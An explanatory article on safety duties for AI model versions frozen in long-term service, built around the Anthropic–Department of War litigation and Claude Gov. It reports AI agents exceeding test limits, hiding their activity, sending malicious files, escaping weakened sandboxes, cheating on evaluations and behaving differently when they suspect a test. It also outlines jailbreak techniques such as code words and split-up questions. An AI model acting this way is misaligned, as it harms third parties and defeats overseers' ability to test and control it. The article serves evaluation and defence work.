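# Safety obligations for AI model versions that are frozen and kept in service for years

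## What is a frozen model version, and why do institutions keep one?

A frozen model version is an artificial intelligence model whose weights stay unchanged for as long as an institution uses it. Weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine how a model responds. Defence departments and other cautious buyers usually freeze a version because an official approval covers only that version. Meanwhile, the developer moves on to newer models, and researchers keep finding faults in the old ones: inputs that defeat a model's safety training (jailbreaks), tendencies to act against the intentions of its developer or user (misalignment), and abilities that earlier tests missed. Safety obligations for frozen versions are the duties to investigate, warn, contain or withdraw when such faults are found. They may fall on the developer, which trains the model; the integrator, which builds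 it into a larger system; or the operator, the institution that uses it.

An unusually detailed public account of one such arrangement comes from a legal dispute between Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude runs on defence networks.

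### Weights, snapshots and safeguards

Given a text x, a language model computes a probability, p_θ(y | x), for every word or word fragment y that might come next, where θ stands for the model's weights. The software picks a y, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Freezing the model fixes θ, but x can still change. Besides the user's question, x can include the operator's standing instructions, documents from a search, the output of tools and notes from earlier sessions. An operator can therefore give a frozen model current news without changing its weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that when ChatGPT recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file, it looks up the information and its weights stay the same.

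Ordinary commercial models also stay fixed between releases and do not learn from their conversations during that time. Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. They then collect feedback, use it to train a new version, and test that version before release. An institution with a frozen version keeps using it after the developer has moved on to a newer one.

Providers use two kinds of names for their models. A snapshot name, such as "GPT-4-0613", refers to one fixed version, and the "0613" gives a date, 13 June. An alias, such as plain "GPT-4", is a name the provider can point to a newer snapshot. Software that calls an alias may therefore get a different model from one week to the next, even if the customer has changed nothing.

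Safeguards are the protections outside the weights, such as input and output filters, monitoring, and limits on access and tools. Whoever runs them can change them without retraining the model. Refusals learned in training, however, are part of the weights, so a frozen version keeps them, along with any weaknesses they have.

### What an authorization covers

Before a US government system goes into service, an authorizing official must sign an authorization to operate (ATO). The official reviews a description of the system, its security measures and the assessors' findings, then accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The signature records a decision about a particular system on a particular date and does not certify that the system is free of flaws. The decision covers the whole system, including its servers, networks, user accounts and model, and is not mainly about what the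 model will answer.

Claude's approvals fit this pattern. In June 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the federal government, and the department authorized Claude at the High level of FedRAMP, the government's programme for vetting cloud services, and at the department's Impact Levels 4 and 5. These are the top grades of cloud security for unclassified and controlled unclassified data. The department and its cloud hosts separately test how each new model behaves. A new version always puts the earlier test results in doubt, and it can also put in doubt the description that an official signed.

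### The case for freezing

Institutions that keep a frozen model version reason that an evaluation covers only the version tested. An evaluator tests a model and writes a report, and the operator then puts that same model into service, so the report describes the model in use. On this view, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative spelled out, an evaluation stays valid until the next update, and then the evaluators have to start again. An operator who accepts an update without new tests is running a model that the report doesn't describe.

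Nobody has a dependable way to carry the old results over to a changed model, even when the change is small. When the Oxford researchers wrote in January 2026, limits on how far a model may drift and methods for showing that a property survives further training did not exist in mature form. Part of the difficulty is that the weights that let a model write code also produce its refusal to write malware, so training aimed at one can disturb the other. The researchers give the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. Users often object to refusals, many of them for legitimate reasons, and the assistant slowly comes to refuse less, although nobody has attacked it. Leading developers did not yet run models that learn in service at scale, but a deliberate update also acts on the same shared weights.

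The argument from testing is limited because, as the same researchers acknowledged, nobody can test every prompt. An accurate report on M can still leave most of its behaviour unexamined, and freezing M preserves the evaluators' findings without adding to them.

Repeatability matters most after something has gone wrong. If an analyst acts on a faulty summary, an investigator who has the same version and a log of the full input x can run the case again. The wording may differ, because the software usually draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, and because servers can round their arithmetic slightly differently from run to run. But the probabilities themselves barely change, so statistics can be compared over time. For example, a version with a true failure rate of 1.2 per cent on a fixed set of 1,000 test prompts will fail 12 of them on average, and between about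 5 and 19 in roughly 95 per cent of runs. If a run a year later gives 40 failures, the cause probably lies outside the weights, perhaps in the instructions, the tools or the serving software. If the provider had updated the model in the meantime, the update would be another possible cause, and the investigator could not easily rule it out.

Fear of losing control over a model also explains why a military operator would want a version that no supplier can change overnight. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable its model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also described a risk of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as the company introduced new data. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had any technical means of doing this to a deployed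 model. The federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the department under a different statute, gave the worry more weight. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes its majority on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

Freezing limits the supplier's influence to the time before delivery but does not remove it. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that on more than one occasion these stopped the model from doing what government users had asked. Such restrictions are part of the weights, so a frozen version will go on refusing. But its tendency to refuse a given request will be the same next year as in the acceptance tests, which gives the operator a chance to discover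 the problem before relying on the model. In California, the department later gave up its claim that Anthropic had back doors into running systems and argued instead that a new model might be delivered with an unapproved modification that was hard to detect. The court there answered that the department tests every model before use and decides when to install a new one.

### Claude Gov on US defence networks

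Claude Gov is a line of models for US national security customers. Only people who work in classified environments have access to it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the department has used Claude Gov since March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. One host is Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* mentions alongside Claude Gov.

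Anthropic trains a model and supplies it to the department or to a prime contractor. The cloud provider and the department then run security tests and their own evaluations. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines for the model and with human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work, but it responds to the department's feedback and requests. Once the model is in operation, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts that the department's users type.

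A programmer can fix a bug in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines and sending out a patch. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude models cannot be fixed this way and that Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. A developer may be able to save work by starting from the old weights, but the new weights will still be different, and the hosts and the department have to test the new model before use. Anthropic can produce the replacement but cannot install it. Until the department approves it, the old version either keeps running with the flaw or stops running.

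Claude Gov has weaker protections outside its weights than commercial Claude. Commercial Claude combines safety training with a usage policy that customers accept and safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov also has safety training, but according to the court, its only live safeguard is a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block prompts or affect the model's behaviour, so a high score helps only if someone on the government's side reads it and acts.

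The usage policy for defence work is purely contractual. In January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic cannot enforce these terms by technical means or directly observe whether the department follows them.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using a general commercial model of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic became aware of this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. On a closed network, by contrast, someone would first have to get the complaint out to the developer. If the refusal came from training, the fix would be a new model for the department to test.

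The technical facts in this account rest largely on declarations from Anthropic's own executives, above all its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, and the company had an obvious interest in showing that it had no control over military systems. But the department offered no evidence against the declarations and itself relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing. That a deployed model does not change by itself also follows from the ordinary cycle of training and release. The evidence is weaker on how well the testing works. The department produced nothing to show that its tests would miss a vulnerability, and this counted against it in court, but it does not establish how many flaws the tests catch.

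### Enclaves, pinned snapshots and downloaded weights

Claude Gov is frozen in a closed enclave, a network that the developer cannot reach from outside. An institution can also pin a snapshot on a commercial service, which means calling it by its fixed name instead of an alias. Or it can download a model's published weights and run the model on machines it chooses. People call the model "frozen" in all three cases, but different parties can make changes in each.

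| | Closed enclave | Pinned snapshot | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the running model | Operator and its approved host | Provider or its cloud partner | Operator |
| Who can change the weights in use | Operator, by approving a replacement from the developer | Provider, though the fixed name implies that it will not | Operator, by retraining or replacing them |
| Who can change filters and monitoring | Operator and host | Provider; the operator can add its own | Operator |
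| Who can change instructions, documents and tools | Operator and integrator | Operator and integrator | Operator and integrator |
| Who can end the service | Operator or host | Provider or operator | Operator |
| What the developer can see of the use | Only what the operator passes on | Whatever the service terms allow | Only what the operator passes on |

A customer who uses a pinned snapshot relies on the provider's promise not to change it, because the customer cannot inspect the weights. The Oxford researchers remarked that there is little transparency about how often commercial models change. Customers can rerun a fixed set of prompts every week and look for shifts, which gives some evidence of whether the model has changed. Even an honest provider can change everything around the weights. When a new jailbreak appears, it can tighten its filters for all customers at once without changing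 the snapshot. That is good for safety, but a customer who tested the snapshot and its filters together in March may see different refusals in April. The provider can also end the freeze by retiring the snapshot, even if the customer is not ready.

Running a model in an enclave keeps the version more firmly fixed, but the operator loses the provider's quick responses to new jailbreaks. A filter that Anthropic adds to its commercial service does not protect Claude Gov. Someone has to bring the filter, or at least news of the jailbreak, to the closed network, and the operator or its host has to install a protection there.

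Operators have the most control when they download the model's weights, including the ability to change the model. The operator can check that every copy matches the version the evaluators tested by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that will almost certainly differ if even one bit of the file differs. It can also retrain the model, or store the weights at lower numerical precision so that they fit on cheaper machines, but either change produces a version that the original tests did not cover. The operator has to supply its own filters and monitoring, because the ones a developer runs on its own service do not come with the weights. The developer can publish a better version and warn about the old one, but it cannot recall the copies and may not know who has them.

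## How can a model that never changes become less safe?

Freezing a model fixes its weights, but its inputs still change. Attackers find new wordings, operators connect new tools, and some of the resulting inputs produce harmful answers that nobody had seen from the model before. People may also discover, a year after approval, a harmful tendency that was in the weights all along. The authorizing official then learns that the risk was always larger than the one they accepted.

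A frozen model becomes more dangerous when people find new jailbreaks or better elicitation methods (ways to draw out what a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training). Late discoveries of misalignment, or of weaknesses in the original tests, correct the estimate of a danger that was there from the first day. An institution has to act in both cases, but after a late discovery it may also have to search its old logs because the model was already in use while the risk was present.

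### New jailbreaks against old refusals

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests partly by showing it examples, including known jailbreaks. Attackers then look for inputs unlike those examples. When they find one, the developer can train its next model against it, but the frozen version keeps the weakness. Jailbreaks also tend to carry over, at least in part, from one model to another, because developers use similar text and training methods. Someone who wants to attack a model on a closed network can therefore practise on a public one.

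The attacker also does not need an account on that network, because a model that summarises foreign documents reads whatever their authors put in them, including any instructions aimed at the model.

This pattern is older than today's language models. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, compared attacks on AI to the cyberattacks of the early 2000s. It predicted that individual attacks would evolve quickly and that comprehensive defences would follow later.

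The best public figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since November 2023. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, general ways round a model's safety rules. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers the first two years of testing. According to the government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies (2025), gives matching figures, with the time needed for some models rising from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The testers still got past the safety rules of every system they tried.

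That is good news for a customer who always uses the newest model. An institution that froze its version just before the improvement still has the 10-minute model. AISI timed models with whatever safeguards their developers had installed, but Claude Gov has no live safeguard that can block a prompt. A time measured on a commercial service could therefore overstate how long the same refusals would last on a defence network.

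Resistance also varies with the kind of request. Davies put the effort needed to break a model's safeguards at about 5 hours for help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, presumably because developers concentrate their defences on the worst outcomes. If an approval file gives only one time, it could come from the best-defended category and be a poor guide to the misuse that concerns the operator. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

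A later release date does not guarantee better defences. In Davies's data, scores on capability tests explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and he credited the gains to engineering effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives July 2026 estimates of what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000. All four models were on the market at the same time, so the developer's investment in defences mattered far more than the model's age.

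A frozen model becomes less safe as attacks on it improve. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can search for jailbreaks, the time human testers took to find one no longer measures how much effort an attack takes.

### Misaligned behaviour found after release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. On 4 August AISI reported that the model had taken actions against real people and organisations during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI gave the model a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, as they normally did at the time, and ran the model without the cyber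 safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

The trade outlet Forkast reported that AISI had made 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, the agent (a model that works through a task by running commands and using tools) proposed a change to software on the code-sharing site GitHub. When the proposal came under public scrutiny, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent malicious files to real people.

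Nine runs in 43 is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. The runs tested one offensive task with an open internet connection and no cyber safeguards. Those conditions are nothing like those of an analyst who has Mythos 5 summarise reports, but they are much closer to those of a military unit that uses a model for offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic's defence policy permitted in January 2026.

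Misbehaviour can also go unnoticed for months in records that the developer holds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. In August it found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. That case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found nothing else as serious.

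In the evaluations, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. That weakens the four cases as evidence of misalignment, since actions that would have been harmless in a simulation did real damage only because of the error. But the cases are good evidence of how long detection can take. The company that trained the model took about seven months to find the January case, even though it had the transcripts and was actively looking. It cannot see what users type into Claude Gov, so on a defence network the job of keeping and searching the logs would fall entirely to the operator.

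Discoveries of this kind can change an official assessment of a model while its weights stay the same. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 recorded that the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk". By the system card for Mythos 5.1, after the incident disclosures, Anthropic had raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low. An official who had relied on the July wording would have had reason to reopen the question.

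### More capability from the same weights

A capability evaluation records what the evaluators could get a model to do with the prompts, tools and computing budget they had. If the model fails to complete a simulated cyberattack, someone with better prompts or more patience may still succeed with the same weights. The evaluation then understates what the model can do, and the gap grows as people learn to use the model better.

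Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase the chance that a model completes a task. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time looks nearly incapable in a test that allows one attempt, but it has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. This calculation assumes that the user can recognise a success, which is easy when the task is to break into a computer but harder when it is to write a sound intelligence assessment.

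On long tasks, an agent needs computing time to explore, make mistakes and recover from them, but evaluators usually cap that time to save money. If the cap stops the agent at step 10 of a 30-step attack, evaluators cannot tell whether it would have reached the end. In early 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular found that agents had higher success rates on cyber tasks when given larger computing budgets. Further work by AISI in the middle of the year showed that raising the cap changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast the most advanced models appeared to improve.

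That last finding complicates any comparison between an old model and a new one. If evaluators tested the old version in 2024 with a small budget and the new version in 2026 with a large one, part of the difference in their scores comes from the budget. The old version may be more capable, and so more dangerous in the wrong hands, than its 2024 results indicate. The evaluators would have to retest it with the larger budget to find out.

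The kinds of test have changed too. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes progressively harder evaluations since 2023, starting with chat-based tests and including simulations of multi-step attacks by April 2026. A chat test gives little evidence of what a model can do once an integrator connects it to a command line, a search engine and a store of notes. The test covered a model that could only answer questions, but the operator may regard the system as still running the approved model, because connecting those tools doesn't change the model's weights.

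Further training can bring out still more, although it produces a new version. Developers sometimes leave dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI found this effective for downloadable protein models, which work with biological molecules, but not necessarily durable when someone trained the model further. This doesn't make an operator's own copy less safe if the operator never retrains it, but the developer's original safety claim no longer holds for everyone else who downloaded the weights.

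An operator in a closed enclave has some control over this growth in capability. Users can still discover better prompts, but the larger jumps require the operator or integrator to change the tools, instructions or computing budget used during the evaluation. Both have good reason to make such changes, since new tools are the obvious way to get more use out of a model they cannot replace.

### Tests that looked stronger than they were

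Test inputs may differ in recognisable ways from the inputs a model receives in service. A test may include an unnaturally tidy file system, an invented company name or a temptation placed too conveniently. If the model has learned to respond differently to such signs, its behaviour in tests will be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

Models now pick up on these signs very often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, as Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask. But the figure means that testers can rule out suspicion in very few cases.

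Suppose, for illustration, that a model has no failures in 1,000 test cases. Statisticians would normally conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate in similar cases is below about 0.3 per cent. But suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of those cases. If suspicion affects its behaviour, only the other 40 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. With no failures in 40 cases, the limit at the same confidence level is about 7 per cent, more than twenty times higher, even though the test report still shows zero failures in 1,000 cases.

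The central question is whether suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour, and developers have published little about it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined what the Mythos 5.2 system card reports. Anthropic reads signs of the model's internal state during automated audits and has a second model score each transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness appears to shape a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. As cheema objected, Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour or in which direction. In some cases, a model that believes the stakes are fictional could behave worse in a test than in reality.

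A model that seldom says it suspects a test may still be able to tell tests from real deployment. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants and looked for sabotage of safety research. They examined separately how readily the models distinguished tests from deployment and how well they could do it. Agents can also learn a lot by exploring their environment. In April 2026 AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks a program can reach. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

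A different weakness of capability tests is that models can cheat on them, which can inflate their scores. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In one evaluation, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test infrastructure. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its cheating monitor may miss cases. An old evaluation may therefore overstate a model's capabilities, so an operator cannot assume that every correction will make the model look more dangerous.

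Testing may be unable to find some faults. An attacker who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The National Academies judged that testing for all possible triggers is intractable. A frozen version keeps any backdoor it had on delivery, and repeating the same acceptance tests every year will not reveal it.

### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

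Anthropic's sandbox tests allow an unusually direct comparison between an older model and its successor. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe the method in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. They give a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and place something outside it that would help finish the task. The test shows whether the model leaves the sandbox and what it does outside.

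*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an account on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Anthropic built 26 flawed sandboxes using several common kinds of isolation and ran more than 1,700 scenarios in them. The bait was a file, a set of credentials or a simulated internet service. Some instructions stressed urgency or told the model to search widely, but none asked or permitted it to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounded the first to prevent real damage. The models ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's products.

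In these weakened-sandbox tests, the older Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, a ratio of nearly 13 to 1, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Opus 5.5, another recent model, did so in 3.3 per cent. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large between the two Mythos models across many hundreds of scenarios, even though many of the scenarios share a sandbox design.

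杨 reports that the newest models, including Mythos 5.2, still reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, though they seldom used what they found. On the strictest count, which includes only use without reasonable authorization, Mythos 5 scored 25.8 per cent, Mythos 5.1 12.7 per cent, and the newest models between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent. The improvement is large whether one counts all use or only this strictest category.

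Suppose an institution had approved Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026 and frozen it. The tendency was already in the weights when the official signed, but the institution had no measurement of it. The model itself did not get worse in November. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment, so a later buyer can see such results before signing. The institution with the frozen model learns about its version only because Anthropic chose to include an older model in the comparison and publish the result.

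The 39 per cent is the chance of misuse when the model has both an opening and a temptation, and both may be rare in real systems. If an operator runs N tasks, a fraction q of them presents a usable opening, and the model exploits an opening with probability r, the expected number of cases is N × q × r. For example, 100,000 tasks a year with an opening in one of every 1,000 would produce 100 openings. At the test rates, that means 39 expected cases a year with Mythos 5 and about 3 with Mythos 5.2. If only one task in a million presents an opening, the expected rate falls to about one case every 26 years with Mythos 5 and one every 320 years with Mythos 5.2. Nobody outside the institution knows q, and the institution probably doesn't know it either.

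Even r may differ in service. The scenarios were deliberately tempting, the operator's instructions may be stricter than those in the test, and a model that suspects it is being tested may show more restraint than it would in real use. Anthropic cautions that the results are not probabilities for real use. It has not established why the newer models improved, but its researchers suspect that training on examples and exercises about respecting boundaries helped. If the exercises resembled Siren, the newer models' advantage could shrink when the temptation takes another form.

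The result is strong evidence that the institution should not rely on Mythos 5 to respect a boundary that the sandbox fails to enforce. The sensible first step is to find and close the gaps in the sandbox, which lowers q whatever the value of r. Measures that leave the weights unchanged can also lower r. In the same tests, Mythos 5's rate on the strictest count fell to 0.1 per cent when it was given clear instructions and its actions were checked.

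### The case for keeping the old model

A cautious official might still prefer the old version because its faults are documented, staff have learned to work around them, and a replacement will have faults that nobody has found yet. A good deal of evidence supports this preference.

Newer models are sometimes less safe than older ones. In September 2026 AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. A model can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Mythos 5.1 had half its predecessor's rate of misaligned use in the sandbox tests, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than recent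 Claude models and more willing to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to in a system prompt.

Mythos 5.2 did far better in the sandbox, but it also had the highest test awareness of the four Claude models that cheema compared, so evaluators have less reason to trust its good results. It is also more capable, so it can do more damage when it does misbehave, even if that happens less often. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, it rediscovered 89.6 per cent, against 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5.

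The official's argument is weakest where it calls a frozen model's faults "known". Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK tests became public about two months after its release, and the January incident took seven months to come to light. People made those discoveries because they were still studying the models. Evaluators tend to move on to the next release, but an attacker who knows that a defence department will run the same version for years has a strong reason to keep studying it. Adversaries may therefore come to understand a frozen version's faults better than its operator does. Knowing about a fault also doesn't protect anyone until the operator acts on it.

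An institution could test its frozen version and the proposed replacement under the same conditions, using current jailbreaks, a realistic computing budget and the tools it connects to the model. This would settle more than arguing about novelty. Evaluators can run such comparisons when they have access to both versions. In April 2026, AISI ran its research-sabotage tests on pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 alongside the already released Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

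Whether the official is right to prefer the old version depends on the model's job. The preference is reasonable for a model that summarises trusted documents, has no tools and passes every result to a human reader, because most of the newly discovered dangers cannot reach it. It is much harder to defend for an agent that holds credentials and reads text from strangers. An institution that runs Mythos 5 in that role knows the model has a serious fault and could switch to a successor that showed it about a thirteenth as often. Unless the institution has contained the fault by other means, waiting to switch is safer only if the successor's unknown faults are very bad.

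## What can be repaired without changing the model?

An operator cannot remove a flaw from a frozen model, but it can often stop the flaw from doing harm. Security engineers use the term "compensating control" for a measure that reduces the risk of a flaw without removing it. For a language model, these controls range from standing instructions added before each request to human review of the output. The exposure window is the time from the discovery of a flaw until the deployed system is protected against it, and it depends largely on how quickly someone can change these controls.

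### System prompts

A system prompt is text from the operator that the software places before every request. The operator or integrator can edit it in minutes without the developer's help, even inside an enclave, so it is usually the fastest repair. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested attacks in which a model must infer the harmful aim from information scattered through a long text. Adding a system prompt that asked the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information made all three models safer. The effect on harmless but sensitive requests varied by model, so an operator has to measure that effect on its own version.

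A safety prompt protects a model less as the text after it gets longer. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) put varying amounts of text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, between a safety prompt and a known jailbreak. The prompt worked about as well as the other defences they tried when there was little text in between, but with a lot of text the model did worse than it did with no safety prompt. A model that reads long documents often has that much text after its prompt. Safety prompts also did much less than the best alternatives against attackers who worked up to a request over several turns, and they had no significant effect on misaligned behaviour in automated audits.

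These experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), prompts work better in models that are good at following instructions. That fits the sandbox tests in which clear instructions and checks on Mythos 5's actions together almost eliminated the worst misuse by the model.

### Input and output classifiers

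A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scores text and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's design. Researchers write a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, called a "constitution". A language model then generates examples of both kinds, and software translates, rewords and disguises them as attackers would. The researchers use these examples to train two classifiers, one to check the guarded model's input and one to check its output. The output classifier updates its score with each word fragment, so it can stop an answer before it is finished.

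Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. But the prototype would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public service, which made it unusable as a product.

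A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, had far smaller drawbacks. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7 per cent. In automated tests, 86 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and fewer than 5 per cent with them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one person found a universal jailbreak against this version in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

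The most encouraging result for the owner of a frozen model comes from Sharma and colleagues, who compared the defences separately. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, safety training reduced the success rate only from about 16 to 14 per cent, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Most of the protection therefore came from the classifiers, which an operator can replace without changing the model.

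*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two ways round the earlier system. Attackers could scatter a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces of code and have the model reassemble it. They could also tell the model to answer in code words, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the output looked innocent on its own. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question.

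To reduce the computation this requires, the researchers added a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the model's activations, the numbers it produces internally as it works. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal and used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run the larger classifier on every exchange.

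Attackers found one serious flaw in this system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four flaws on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The evidence that the new system needs less computing power is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. Outside the bounty programme, experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

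A probe works only with the model version whose activations it was trained on. A frozen model's internal calculations don't change, so its probe remains usable, but a probe for a newer model won't work on it. The developer would have to keep training probes for a version it may no longer sell. A separate classifier works on ordinary text, so in principle it can guard any model.

A filter that wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of requests would block about five a day for an operator that receives 10,000. That rate comes from general commercial traffic, though. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false refusals on chemistry questions, so a filter could block a large share of the legitimate requests from a military unit that works on defence against chemical weapons.

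### Adapting a filter after a new jailbreak

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that defenders focus on spotting and quickly blocking new jailbreaks, because no fixed defence withstands every attack. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write many variations on each, and retrained an input classifier on the results. The success rate fell more than 240-fold for further attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for altered versions, while refusals of harmless requests rose slightly.

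A much simpler method also worked. A language model wrote text patterns that matched the known attacks, and software blocked any input that fitted one. With one example of each attack strategy, this method reduced the success rate of the same attacks more than 15-fold, although it was less effective against altered versions. A list of patterns is easy to carry into an enclave, inspect and install, and it needs no training hardware. An operator could use it as a stopgap while waiting for a better classifier.

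Both methods depend on someone recognising a successful jailbreak afterwards, which in an enclave is up to the operator and its host.

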